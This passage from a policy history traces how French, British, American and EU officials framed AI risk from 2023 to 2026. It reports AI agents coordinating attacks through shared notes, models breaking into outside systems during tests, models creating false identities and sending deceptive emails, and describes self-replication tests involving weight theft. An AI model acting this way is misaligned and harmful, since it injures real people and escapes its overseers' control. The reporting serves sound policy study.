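The last reply seems the safest for the Commission because it does not depend on regulating the test itself. Officials could ask whether OpenAI and Anthropic had reassessed the models they were selling in Europe, and in the October requests they did ask what had changed in the companies' risk assessments. If any of the escaped models was already on sale, the exemption would be even harder to invoke. People familiar with the matter also made a bolder claim to Bloomberg, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

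Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act. This suggests that the company thought the Act might apply, but under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The dispute arises because the EU chose in 2021 to regulate AI through product law, which applies once something is sold. That works well for toys and lifts, which can't hurt anyone until they leave the factory, but a model with access to computers can do damage before its developer decides whether to sell it. If the courts accept the lawyers' reading, a company could run its most dangerous model internally for months with few duties under the Act. Closing this gap would require amending the Act so that its duties begin with training or internal use. China's 2023 rules for generative AI have a similar gap.

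## 2024 to 2026: France and Britain revise their accounts

The uncertainty over how EU law applies to testing makes national institutes important, because they can examine a model before release if its developer agrees. Britain created such an institute in 2023, and France announced one in 2025. Over the same period, French advisers gave existential risk a little more attention than Villani's team had, and British ministers began to talk more about criminals and hostile states.

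### The French commission of 2024

In September 2023 the French government appointed the French Artificial Intelligence Commission to help put the country at the forefront of AI. The economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, a former telecommunications executive, led it. The other members included Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta, Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and Cédric O, a former minister who advised Mistral, as well as a trade unionist and several academics. In March 2024 the commission delivered its report, *AI* (2024), to President Macron.

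They titled the first part "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it" and assured readers that today's AI "will not lead to the end of humanity". They sorted the risks into three groups. Risks of *imperfection* include false or biased answers. *Malicious use* includes cybercrime and disinformation. *Systemic* risks affect society as a whole and include lost jobs, concentrated power and the possible threat to human existence.

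The commission gave two main reasons for not putting existential risk first. No AI could yet surpass people at every task, and machines would probably overtake people gradually, which would presumably leave governments time to react. The second reason is weakened by the fact that gradual progress can still have sudden effects. A model that gets only slightly better at hacking may become able to break out of a test machine.

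The commission concluded that existential threats "cannot constitute the alpha and omega of our approach", but it called for vigilance and wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems and spot new risks early. This was an improvement on Villani's team, who had proposed no research on such threats. But the commission does not seem to have studied the opposing view very carefully. Its footnote to a famous warning about human extinction cites a different open letter, which asked for a pause in AI development.

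When the French Artificial Intelligence Commission wrote about losing control, it usually meant France losing control of its future to other countries. It compared this danger to the decline of imperial China, whose rulers had restricted foreign trade partly because they feared new technology. By the commission's figures, Chinese income per head was only 10% to 20% below that of Britain or France in the mid-17th century, but only a fifth of theirs two centuries later. Historians have many other explanations for that decline, but the example shows what the members feared most. This sense of control is close to the political meaning of "controllable" in China's 2017 plan.

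### Jobs, open models and dependence

The commission expected AI to change most jobs and directly replace about 5% of them. It compared 321 French companies that had adopted AI between 2018 and 2020 with 897 that had not, and found that employment grew faster at the adopters. However, companies that used AI for marketing or administration cut some mid-level office jobs.

This comparison cannot show what happens to national employment, because a company that adopts AI may grow by taking customers from competitors, who then lay off workers. The commission acknowledged this problem and cited American research that found gains across whole sectors. But most of that evidence predates ChatGPT, and a study of American freelancers found they had less work and lower pay after its release.

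The commission worried about concentration of power. It noted that one American company held 80% of the world market for designing graphics processors, the chips used to train large models, and that three others had captured 80% of the growth in French spending on cloud infrastructure and applications. It wanted European competition authorities to act before companies became dominant, and it wanted more support for open models, which anyone can download and modify.

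The commission argued that open models posed no significantly greater risk than closed ones. It cited a RAND study which found that models of the time made biological attacks no easier to plan than an internet search did. It accepted that open models made disinformation cheaper to produce, but said restricting new ones would achieve little because existing models could already be used this way.

That argument was reasonable for the models of early 2024, but it is a poor basis for a permanent policy. A later open model might help someone make a biological weapon and, as participants at Bletchley had warned, nobody could withdraw it. LeCun and Mensch also worked for companies that published open models, which doesn't make the argument wrong but is a reason to seek an independent view.

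The members worried about dependence on foreign AI partly for cultural reasons. They observed that French people credit Clément Ader with the first aeroplane flight, while ChatGPT credited the Wright brothers even when asked from France. They also worried about using systems in defence or energy without knowing how foreign companies had trained them. But they rejected self-sufficiency because they thought France would lose too much by waiting for European products.

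### €27 billion for AI, €15 million for evaluation

The commission made 25 recommendations and estimated that they would cost the public about €27 billion over five years. These are some of the main ones:

| Proposal | Cost over five years | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A European industry for AI chips | €7.7 billion | Less dependence on foreign suppliers |
| Digital tools and AI in public services | €5.5 billion | Faster adoption |
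| Support for AI companies and business transformation | €3.6 billion | Stronger French competitors |
| Health data and tools for carers | €3 billion | Better care |
| AI teaching in schools and universities | €1.2 billion | More skilled people |
| A diplomatic campaign for world governance of AI | €300 million | Common rules and audits |
| Evaluation of AI systems | €15 million | Reliable and safe products |
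| Research on jobs | €5 million | Better evidence |
| Monitoring of market concentration | Nothing | Fair competition |

Evaluation would have received about €1 in every €1,800 of the proposed spending. Britain's taskforce had started with £100 million. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission also wanted a different kind of evaluation from Britain's, focused largely on standards that a hospital or an employer could use to judge whether a product was reliable and fair. It opposed making one French "AI Safety Office" solely responsible for applying the EU's AI Act, because the authorities that already supervised each market would then learn less about AI.

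By the reading test, the budget mainly addresses danger from dependence and slow adoption, which again fall outside the three sources. The smaller proposals on evaluation and competition address danger from institutional failure.

The commission's most ambitious diplomatic proposal was a World AI Organization. Governments and international bodies would hold half the seats, and individuals from research, companies, public-interest groups and local territories would hold the other half. The organization would set binding standards for AI systems and assess the scientific evidence on AI, as the UN's climate panel does for climate change. The commission wanted France to launch it at the AI summit it was about to host. The commission had counted at least fifty international forums on AI, and judged that none had the resources or legitimacy to govern AI effectively.

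### The Paris summit

Macron and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Bouverot was Macron's envoy for it. The organisers had dropped "safety" from the name used for the Bletchley summit and widened the agenda to include jobs, energy use and investment. Macron announced €109 billion of planned private investment in AI in France.

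About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. They promised to widen access to AI, avoid concentrated markets, protect the quality of work and reduce AI's environmental impact. These concerns closely match the French commission's. On safety, the signatories praised the earlier summits, noted the companies' voluntary commitments and promised to keep addressing risks to reliable information. Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, this one contained no warning of catastrophic harm or of AI systems escaping control.

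The United States and Britain refused to sign. The American government gave no detailed explanation, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and that countries that partnered with authoritarian governments would let those governments into their information systems.

A British spokesperson complained that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Britain therefore objected partly because the declaration contained too little about danger, while Vance objected to dwelling on danger at all. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called the summit a missed opportunity because he wanted governments to treat the risks of advanced AI more urgently.

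Nobody founded the commission's proposed World AI Organization in Paris, but the commission had more success with its proposal for a fund for AI projects in the public interest, for which it had suggested an annual budget of €500 million. France and its partners launched a foundation called Current AI with an initial $400 million, led by commission member Martin Tisné. As after the Villani report, it was easier to agree on money for projects than on powers to inspect companies.

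### INESIA, the French institute

The French government also announced a National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of Artificial Intelligence, known as INESIA from its French initials. Clara Chappaz, the minister responsible for AI, presented it as a way to coordinate national work on AI security, ActuIA reported. INESIA is a partnership of four existing bodies:

- **ANSSI**, the national cybersecurity agency;
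- **Inria**, the national institute for computer science research;
- **LNE**, the national measurement and testing laboratory;
- **PEReN**, the online platforms unit.

Its remit covers systemic risks to national security, technical help with applying AI regulation, and the performance and reliability of models. All three sources of danger could fit within this remit, but loss of control does not have its own heading, unlike in the British institute's founding plan. The partnership is also consistent with the commission's advice to spread expertise among existing bodies, although the drawback is that each of them has other work to do.

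The economy ministry's directorate for business steers INESIA together with the SGDSN, the secretariat that coordinates defence and security for the prime minister. In a hearing published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the SGDSN listed INESIA's first work programme among its 2025 achievements, alongside strategies for space, cybersecurity and information manipulation. Officials who spend most of their time on hostile states may look for human intent first. ANSSI's contribution to the Paris summit had a similar focus. ANSSI (2025) described a crisis exercise in which public and private organisations practised responding to cyber threats to AI systems.

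In September 2026, Inria launched a programme to evaluate the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026) put its budget at €13.5 million. That is nearly as much as the commission had wanted to spend on evaluation over five years. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) reported on 7 December that INESIA had published its first work. It presented the institute as a way for France to gain influence in AI safety while the country lagged far behind the United States and China in building models.

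### Four French accounts from 2026

The Cour des comptes notes that Macron announced a third phase of the national AI strategy at the Paris summit and that the government filled in the details over the following months. Since then, official French documents have tended to deal with one danger at a time.

In February 2026 the French government published a strategy against information manipulation. The SGDSN coordinates it, with help from VIGINUM, the agency that detects foreign interference online. The main danger it describes is human intent, specifically that of foreign powers trying to deceive voters. The government wanted to detect such campaigns, identify those responsible and get online platforms and AI services to help protect public debate.

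That April the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, an official advisory council, responded to Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *IA et cybersécurité* (2026) described reactions ranging "from panic to denial" and placed the model in the long contest between attackers and defenders. This framing makes sense when people direct the attacks, but it is less useful when a model starts one itself, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did during tests that became public a few months later.

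The council (CIANum) also sponsored a report on generative AI and human vulnerability that was more critical of companies. Nearly half of French people regularly use generative AI, according to *IA : tous vulnérables*, a page from France's national research centre, CNRS. The council examined chatbots that flatter users and imitate human feeling to keep them talking. It connected the resulting emotional dependence to design choices and business models, and paid particular attention to children and AI toys. Most of this is institutional failure, since a company that rewards its engineers for longer conversations can harm a lonely teenager without meaning to. The report also covered deepfakes and fraud, where the danger comes from human intent.

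Concern about dependence had the most direct effect on how the state itself used AI. In June 2026 the minister David Amiel presented a plan for "sovereign" AI in the civil service, and the government began giving all its staff approved tools. To protect sensitive data, it barred officials from using products such as ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026). Villani's team had complained eight years earlier about ministries' reliance on American software.

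Macron remained interested in safety. Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that he had invited European researchers and practitioners to a meeting on AI security on 9 November. A meeting is weak evidence of policy, but his government had shown little interest in the subject in 2018.

### A British plan for growth

Britain's new Labour government had also decided that its greatest problem was using too little AI. In January 2025 it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, by Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped organise the Bletchley summit. His 50 recommendations included expanding the state's computing capacity for AI twentyfold by 2030, speeding up planning permission for data centres in special zones, and getting public services to adopt AI faster. Ministers accepted nearly all of them.

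The plan focused much less on danger than the British papers of 2023 had, but Clifford recommended that the government keep supporting and expanding the AI Safety Institute. Ministers saw safety partly as a condition for growth. In a statement reproduced in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), they wrote that none of the promised prosperity was possible "unless we can mitigate the risks that AI presents".

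### Three explanations for one new name

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. His department's announcement (DSIT, 2025) called this a "reset". Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, but he also promised a "renewed focus".

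The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's laboratory. The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", which eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called a significant departure from its original mandate.

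Ten days later Kyle explained the name in two documents published on the same day. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. All of these start with a person who means harm. But in a statement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), he cited Bengio's international report and warned that risks might also come "from the models themselves". Someone who read only the letter would conclude that the government had dropped autonomous systems from its account of the danger, which the statement contradicts.

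### What the institute did under the new name

The institute's publications after February 2025 are better evidence than either document. That April its researchers released RepliBench, a set of 65 tasks that test whether a model could copy itself without permission. A model would have to obtain money or computing power, steal its own weights, install itself on new machines and keep running there. The tasks cover these stages separately, so researchers can see which one stops a model. The best models could already rent servers and extract weights from weakly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks or build copies that would keep running for long.

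In December 2025 the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests were simplified, so the 60% figure is not an estimate of how often a model could survive on the internet. The report does show that the institute was still measuring the ability that most directly concerns loss of control.

The institute also expanded its alignment research. One of its proposals used *debate*, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a less capable judge decides which is right. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending one, so a person could supervise a system that knows more than they do. The researchers listed the assumptions that would have to hold for this to make a system safe, including that training leads the debaters to honest strategies, but nobody had established all of them.

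In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside researchers. Its backers included Canada's AI safety institute, charities, and companies such as Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. By February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the fund had grown to £27 million, and the institute had chosen about 60 projects in eight countries. The companies have a possible conflict of interest, since they would benefit from research that makes their products look controllable. But they also have the models and computing power that many alignment experiments need.

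The institute also continued its research on society. In December 2025 its researchers and their colleagues published experiments in *Science* in which nearly 77,000 British participants discussed political issues with chatbots. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. In December 2026 the institute reported that frontier models were becoming harder to oversee.

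### Did the new name change the work?

Critics had some grounds for expecting a large change. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute, an American research group, interpreted the partnership with the defence laboratory as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. It warned that the models' own security flaws made this dangerous. The timing also suggested that Britain wanted to please Washington, where the new administration disliked talk of safety. An institute that no longer focuses on bias is also less likely to notice if a model treats job applicants or benefit claimants unfairly.

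However, most of the work that Kyle listed was not new, because weapons and hacking had been among the institute's priorities since 2023. The self-replication tests and the Alignment Project, a new fund for alignment research, came after the renaming. The fund suggests that ministers did not want the institute to stop working on autonomous systems.

The renaming therefore changed the institute's work less than the announcement implied. The institute dropped bias, added crime, and expanded its work on loss of control. The renaming probably did not cause that expansion, because the institute had planned such research from the start and models were becoming more capable. The new name may have made the work easier to defend to ministers who cared more about national security than about AI safety, though there is little public evidence for this.

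### The British bill that did not arrive

The institute still had no legal power to demand a model. In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour had promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI, and the government repeated the idea in the King's Speech that July. In November 2024 Kyle said a bill would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the institute independent of ministers.

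By the end of 2025 the government had not introduced that bill. Ministers had delayed it while they considered the new American administration's position and argued with musicians, writers and publishers over whether AI companies could train on copyrighted work. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced his own bill to create an AI authority in March 2025, but private members' bills rarely become law without the government's support. AI companies could still decline to take part in Britain's publicly funded tests of whether a model could escape, which were among the most detailed in the world.

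## 2025 to 2026: the United States moves from rivals and criminals to company controls

Most of the companies whose models Britain wanted to test are American. In January 2025 the US government stopped requiring them to report safety tests, because President Trump thought the main danger was losing the lead in AI. By September 2026, after models from several companies had broken into outside systems, Trump had signed a one-page accord with six of the companies. The accord covers dangers from criminals, careless developers and machines that act on their own, and it leaves the companies to deal with all three.

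### The repeal and the renamed institute

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He told officials to undo anything done under Biden's order that stood in the way of American dominance, and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. Biden's order had counted evading human control among the abilities that make a model dangerous, while the only fault in AI systems mentioned in Trump's was ideological bias.

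Biden's administration had also set up an AI Safety Institute inside NIST. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center would remain the industry's main contact for voluntary testing but concentrate on "demonstrable" risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It would also help protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation.

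CAISI's new remit mentioned models that secretly misbehave only in connection with adversaries' models, where a foreign developer might have planted the behaviour. In September 2025 it published its first big evaluation, of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Testers found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. They also counted how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's claims. Britain's renamed institute, by contrast, kept testing whether models could escape.

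### The dangers in the Action Plan

The action plan came out on 23 July 2025. The White House's *Winning the Race* (2025) opens with a statement by Trump that the country must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, notes that the plan applies mainly to the government and not to companies. Its drafters described at least six dangers:

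| Danger | Main remedies | Source of danger |
|---|---|---|
| China or another rival takes the lead | Faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI to allies, stricter controls on chips | Human intent, and lost leadership |
| Someone uses AI to make a biological weapon | Federally funded laboratories must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers | Human intent |
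| Attackers use AI to hack, or tamper with AI systems | Shared warnings among operators of critical infrastructure, and plans for responding to AI incidents | Human intent |
| Models have a political slant | Neutrality as a condition of federal contracts | Between human intent and institutional failure |
| Regulation slows companies down | A review of federal rules, and less AI funding for states with burdensome laws | None of the three |
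| Nobody can fully explain or predict what models do | Research on interpretability, control and robustness | Autonomous systems |

Obama's advisers had feared that software would copy society's prejudices, but Trump's feared that developers had overcorrected and introduced a political slant. They wanted NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. A companion order allowed agencies to buy only language models that prioritise "accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality", as the law firm Akin Gump put it in *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). It is hard to say what would breach this rule, because people with different politics disagree about which answers are neutral.

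America's AI Action Plan said that developers understand in general how language models work but often cannot explain a particular output, which makes the models hard to predict. It proposed a research programme on three subjects, led by DARPA, the defence research agency. *Interpretability* means finding out from a model's internal workings why it behaves as it does. *Control* means keeping a system within limits, ideally even if it tries to get round them. *Robustness* means continuing to work properly under attack.

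The plan's stated reason for the research was that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The American commission of 2021 had made the same argument. The research could be valuable whatever the motive, since a method for explaining why a model mistook a lorry for a tank might also reveal that a coding agent was ignoring its instructions. But the plan set no budget or deadline for the programme and did not call for tests of whether a model could escape.

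By December 2025, states had begun to regulate AI, while Congress had passed no general law. That month, Trump's order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) linked American leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains" and told the Justice Department to form a team to challenge state AI laws in court. It also criticised a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado was mainly concerned with institutional failure, but Trump saw the law itself as the danger because he said it might force models to give false answers.

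### The order of June 2026

Some officials came to want more oversight because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. In early May 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the White House might set up a group to oversee the testing of powerful models before release. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, welcomed this as "a recognition that Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin 2026, *White House working group on AI*).

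Companies complained about the first version of the resulting order, and the White House withdrew it. Under an early outline, the government would have asked them for access to their models for 90 days before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the final version reduced this to 30 days. Trump signed it on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

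In Section 1, which states the order's purpose, Trump praised his government for refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", then accepted that advanced AI creates new problems for national security. He wanted to protect computer systems from "external threats" and American inventions from theft by adversaries. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observed that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and an "emerging attack vector", a route that an attacker can use.

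Section 2, on defence, gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian networks, and to make security tools easier to get for bodies such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The Treasury would form a clearinghouse with AI companies to find software flaws, decide which were most urgent and distribute the repairs. The order also called for more hiring through the US Tech Force, a recruitment scheme that had brought in ten people by late May, according to Defense One. These measures were meant to stop human attackers, but repairing software also makes a hospital safer from an AI agent that has got out of a test environment.

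Section 3 deals with the models themselves, in three steps:

1. Officials develop a classified test of how well models can hack, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models pass the threshold. Each of these is a "covered frontier model".
3. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They may also work with officials to choose those partners, who can use the early access to improve their defences.

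Biden's order named three dangerous abilities, and Trump's definition kept only cyberattacks. A model that deceived its overseers or explained how to grow a virus would not be covered unless it was also good enough at hacking. The 30 days come shortly before release, so a company could use a model internally for months before any official saw it.

The last clause of Section 3 states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval for new models. This is narrower than a ban on agencies requiring licences, which is how Defense One described it. The clause only rules out Section 3 as a source of that power, and Congress could still grant it.

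Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers or to commit another crime during a break-in. It names the federal laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud, and refers to people who employ AI agents to access data illegally. Under the computer crime law, prosecutors generally have to prove that someone gained access knowingly or intentionally. They could prove this of a thief who sends an agent into a bank's computers, but probably not of a developer whose agent got in during a test, because nobody at the company intended it.

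In the order, therefore, the danger comes from human intent. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) listed the order alongside the Action Plan and the repeal of Biden's policies, as part of the same pursuit of dominance. The order was still a change, because for the first time since the repeal the president was asking companies to show the government their most capable models before release.

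### A rulebook the public cannot read

Officials presented the voluntary framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House on 4 August, and the companies agreed to it. The government decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told her that nobody had clearly defined either condition.

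During a review, the company would keep the model in a secure environment, log who used it and limit its own employees' access. These measures could reduce the danger of a company relying on an unreleased model internally, but only while the review lasted. Open models seem to fall outside the framework. Nolan pointed out that this excludes the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Smaller American laboratories feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval.

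Critics who usually disagree with each other disliked the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". He had a point, because even a voluntary review can be hard for a company to refuse if the government is also an important customer.

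### Agents outside their tests

About a month after the June order, OpenAI disclosed the first of the summer's break-ins, and Anthropic soon disclosed its own. Nolan reported that the OpenAI episode began in early May, when agents struggling with security tasks started leaving notes for one another in an internal software store. The notes grew into a kind of message board where the agents shared unfinished attacks and divided up the work.

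Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test and made changes there. The testing firm Irregular had misconfigured the test environment, and stressed that the model had not escaped from a closed environment. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating false identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards, but its researchers did not fully understand why the models had turned from the test to real targets.

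These cases do not fit well with the June order's account of the danger. No criminal or foreign state was involved, so neither prosecutors nor export controls could have prevented them. Several of the models got out because of testers' mistakes, and the institutional failure may extend to senior management. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report from the end of September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. But mistakes do not explain what the models did once they were outside.

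### The accord of 29 September

Trump invited technology executives to lunch at the White House on 29 September 2026. He and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) went through the text almost line by line. Each company promises "four layers of controls and audits":

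| Promise | Source of danger | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1: monitor what models can do in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry | Mostly human intent | The company |
| Layer 1: monitor models' alignment, and ensure that they do not hack or enter systems "in unintended ways" | Autonomous systems | The company |
| Layer 2: an internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Institutional failure | The company |
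| Layer 3: an independent auditor or evaluator checks the controls again | Institutional failure | An outside firm working with the company |
| Layer 4: a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed | Institutional failure | The company's board |

The one-page accord covers all three sources of danger, as the much longer Action Plan did. Whether the danger is a terrorist or a disobedient model, its remedy is better internal supervision at the company. The accord gives no agency new powers or funding, and it does not require that anyone outside the company see the auditor's findings.

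The clause on unintended access is the most direct statement about autonomous systems that Trump had signed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connected it with the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The clause is also the hardest promise to keep, because no developer can guarantee that its software is free of unknown flaws like the one OpenAI's models escaped through. A company could promise to limit what an agent can reach, watch it during the test and stop it quickly, but the accord does not specify these measures.

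The other layers would have helped in some of the summer's cases. An internal team assigned to check test environments might well have found the open connection at Anthropic. An outside evaluator is not a sure safeguard, since Irregular made the mistake in Meta's case and the British institute had trouble in its own tests. The fourth layer is probably the most useful, because it lets safety staff reach directors when executives ignore them. It works only if those directors are willing to delay a profitable product.

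Much of the accord resembles the EU's Code of Practice, which also asks for outside evaluators and independent oversight within the company. Meta had refused to sign the Code but signed the accord. The Code is much longer, and under it companies send test results to an office that can investigate and impose fines. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mascellino noted that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

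The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Until then, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, might provide limited enforcement. It has often treated a broken public promise about privacy as deception, and it could try the same argument against a company that announced an audit and never carried it out. But the accord is so short that it contains few exact promises for the FTC to enforce.

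### A new name for AI

On the same day, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order that directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". His science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). Existing legal definitions stay the same for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name*).

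Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far surpasses people at nearly everything, and the White House used it in roughly that sense in 2016, when it set the subject aside. Official American usage now also applies the phrase to ordinary AI, such as spam filters. That makes the danger of the hypothetical system harder to discuss, because an official who promises to lead the world in super intelligence may mean a better chatbot or a machine that nobody could control.

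### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump named four officials to lead a task force on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is in charge, and the others are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reported that no statute gives the group authority.

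The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period ending on 12 February 2027. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual uses, and "model control and accountability". The first two continue the concerns of the Action Plan. The third adds autonomous systems and institutional failure to the official list of risks. However, Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the members discussed no new laws or rules.

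The leaders' message to companies was stricter than the accord. Stan said they would not tolerate companies that reported problems late, did too little to fix them or refused to take responsibility. Michael is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. The leaders' first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. A reporting system would fill one of the accord's largest gaps, but without a law the task force cannot fine a company that reports late.

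The administration is divided over AI oversight. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that Wiles and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had privately pushed for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews of new models. The Commerce Department manages those reviews, which had already covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Michael, who is responsible for the early warning system, and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, are wary of anything that might slow development or protect the largest companies from competition. Kupor said the differences matter little because everyone agrees that "we need to win".

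### The case for self-policing

Kupor's main argument is that AI changes too fast for legislation, so rules based on what officials know today could soon be obsolete and have unintended effects. That is a fair criticism of some rules, such as a fixed threshold for computing power, but a weaker argument against a duty to report break-ins or admit inspectors. Airlines' duty to report serious accidents has stayed relevant through decades of changes in aircraft.

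He and other officials also believe that audits and reports to the board have consequences under securities law that rival government oversight. Once directors have a written warning, they cannot easily claim ignorance, and investors may sue if the company has misled them about its controls. This gives the accord more force than a purely voluntary agreement would have. But because securities law protects investors, it does much less for a hospital whose records an agent has copied, unless the break-in also lowers the company's share price.

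In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, thought self-regulation could be effective, but only if companies worked with the government and others. The signatories and the White House disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the government's preference for working with companies over regulating them.

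Outside critics objected that nobody can check companies' assurances. A *Newsweek* commentary, summarised by Newsroom America (2026), called morality a poor way to regulate the most advanced AI. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026) described a report by the news site India Narrative, which argued that Washington would depend on companies' assurances until it could assess advanced systems independently. This slightly understates the government's ability to assess models, since it already reviews them through the Commerce Department and can draw on the NSA's classified tests. But companies can decline those reviews, and the classified tests measure hacking ability, which does not show whether a model will try to escape its test environment.

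None of the accord's four layers mentions extinction. Anthropic was more direct with prospective investors, warning in a leaked share prospectus, which Reuters reported on that week, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Securities law encourages this kind of disclosure by making a company harder to sue over a risk it has disclosed, but it does not require the company to reduce that risk.

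## 2023 to 2026: China writes loss of control into its frameworks

In November 2026, seven weeks after American companies signed the White House accord, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal warned that AI could threaten human survival. Chinese officials had written more and more about loss of control since 2023, but mostly in voluntary guidance. Binding rules still deal mainly with what the public reads and watches.

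### An initiative and a Party resolution

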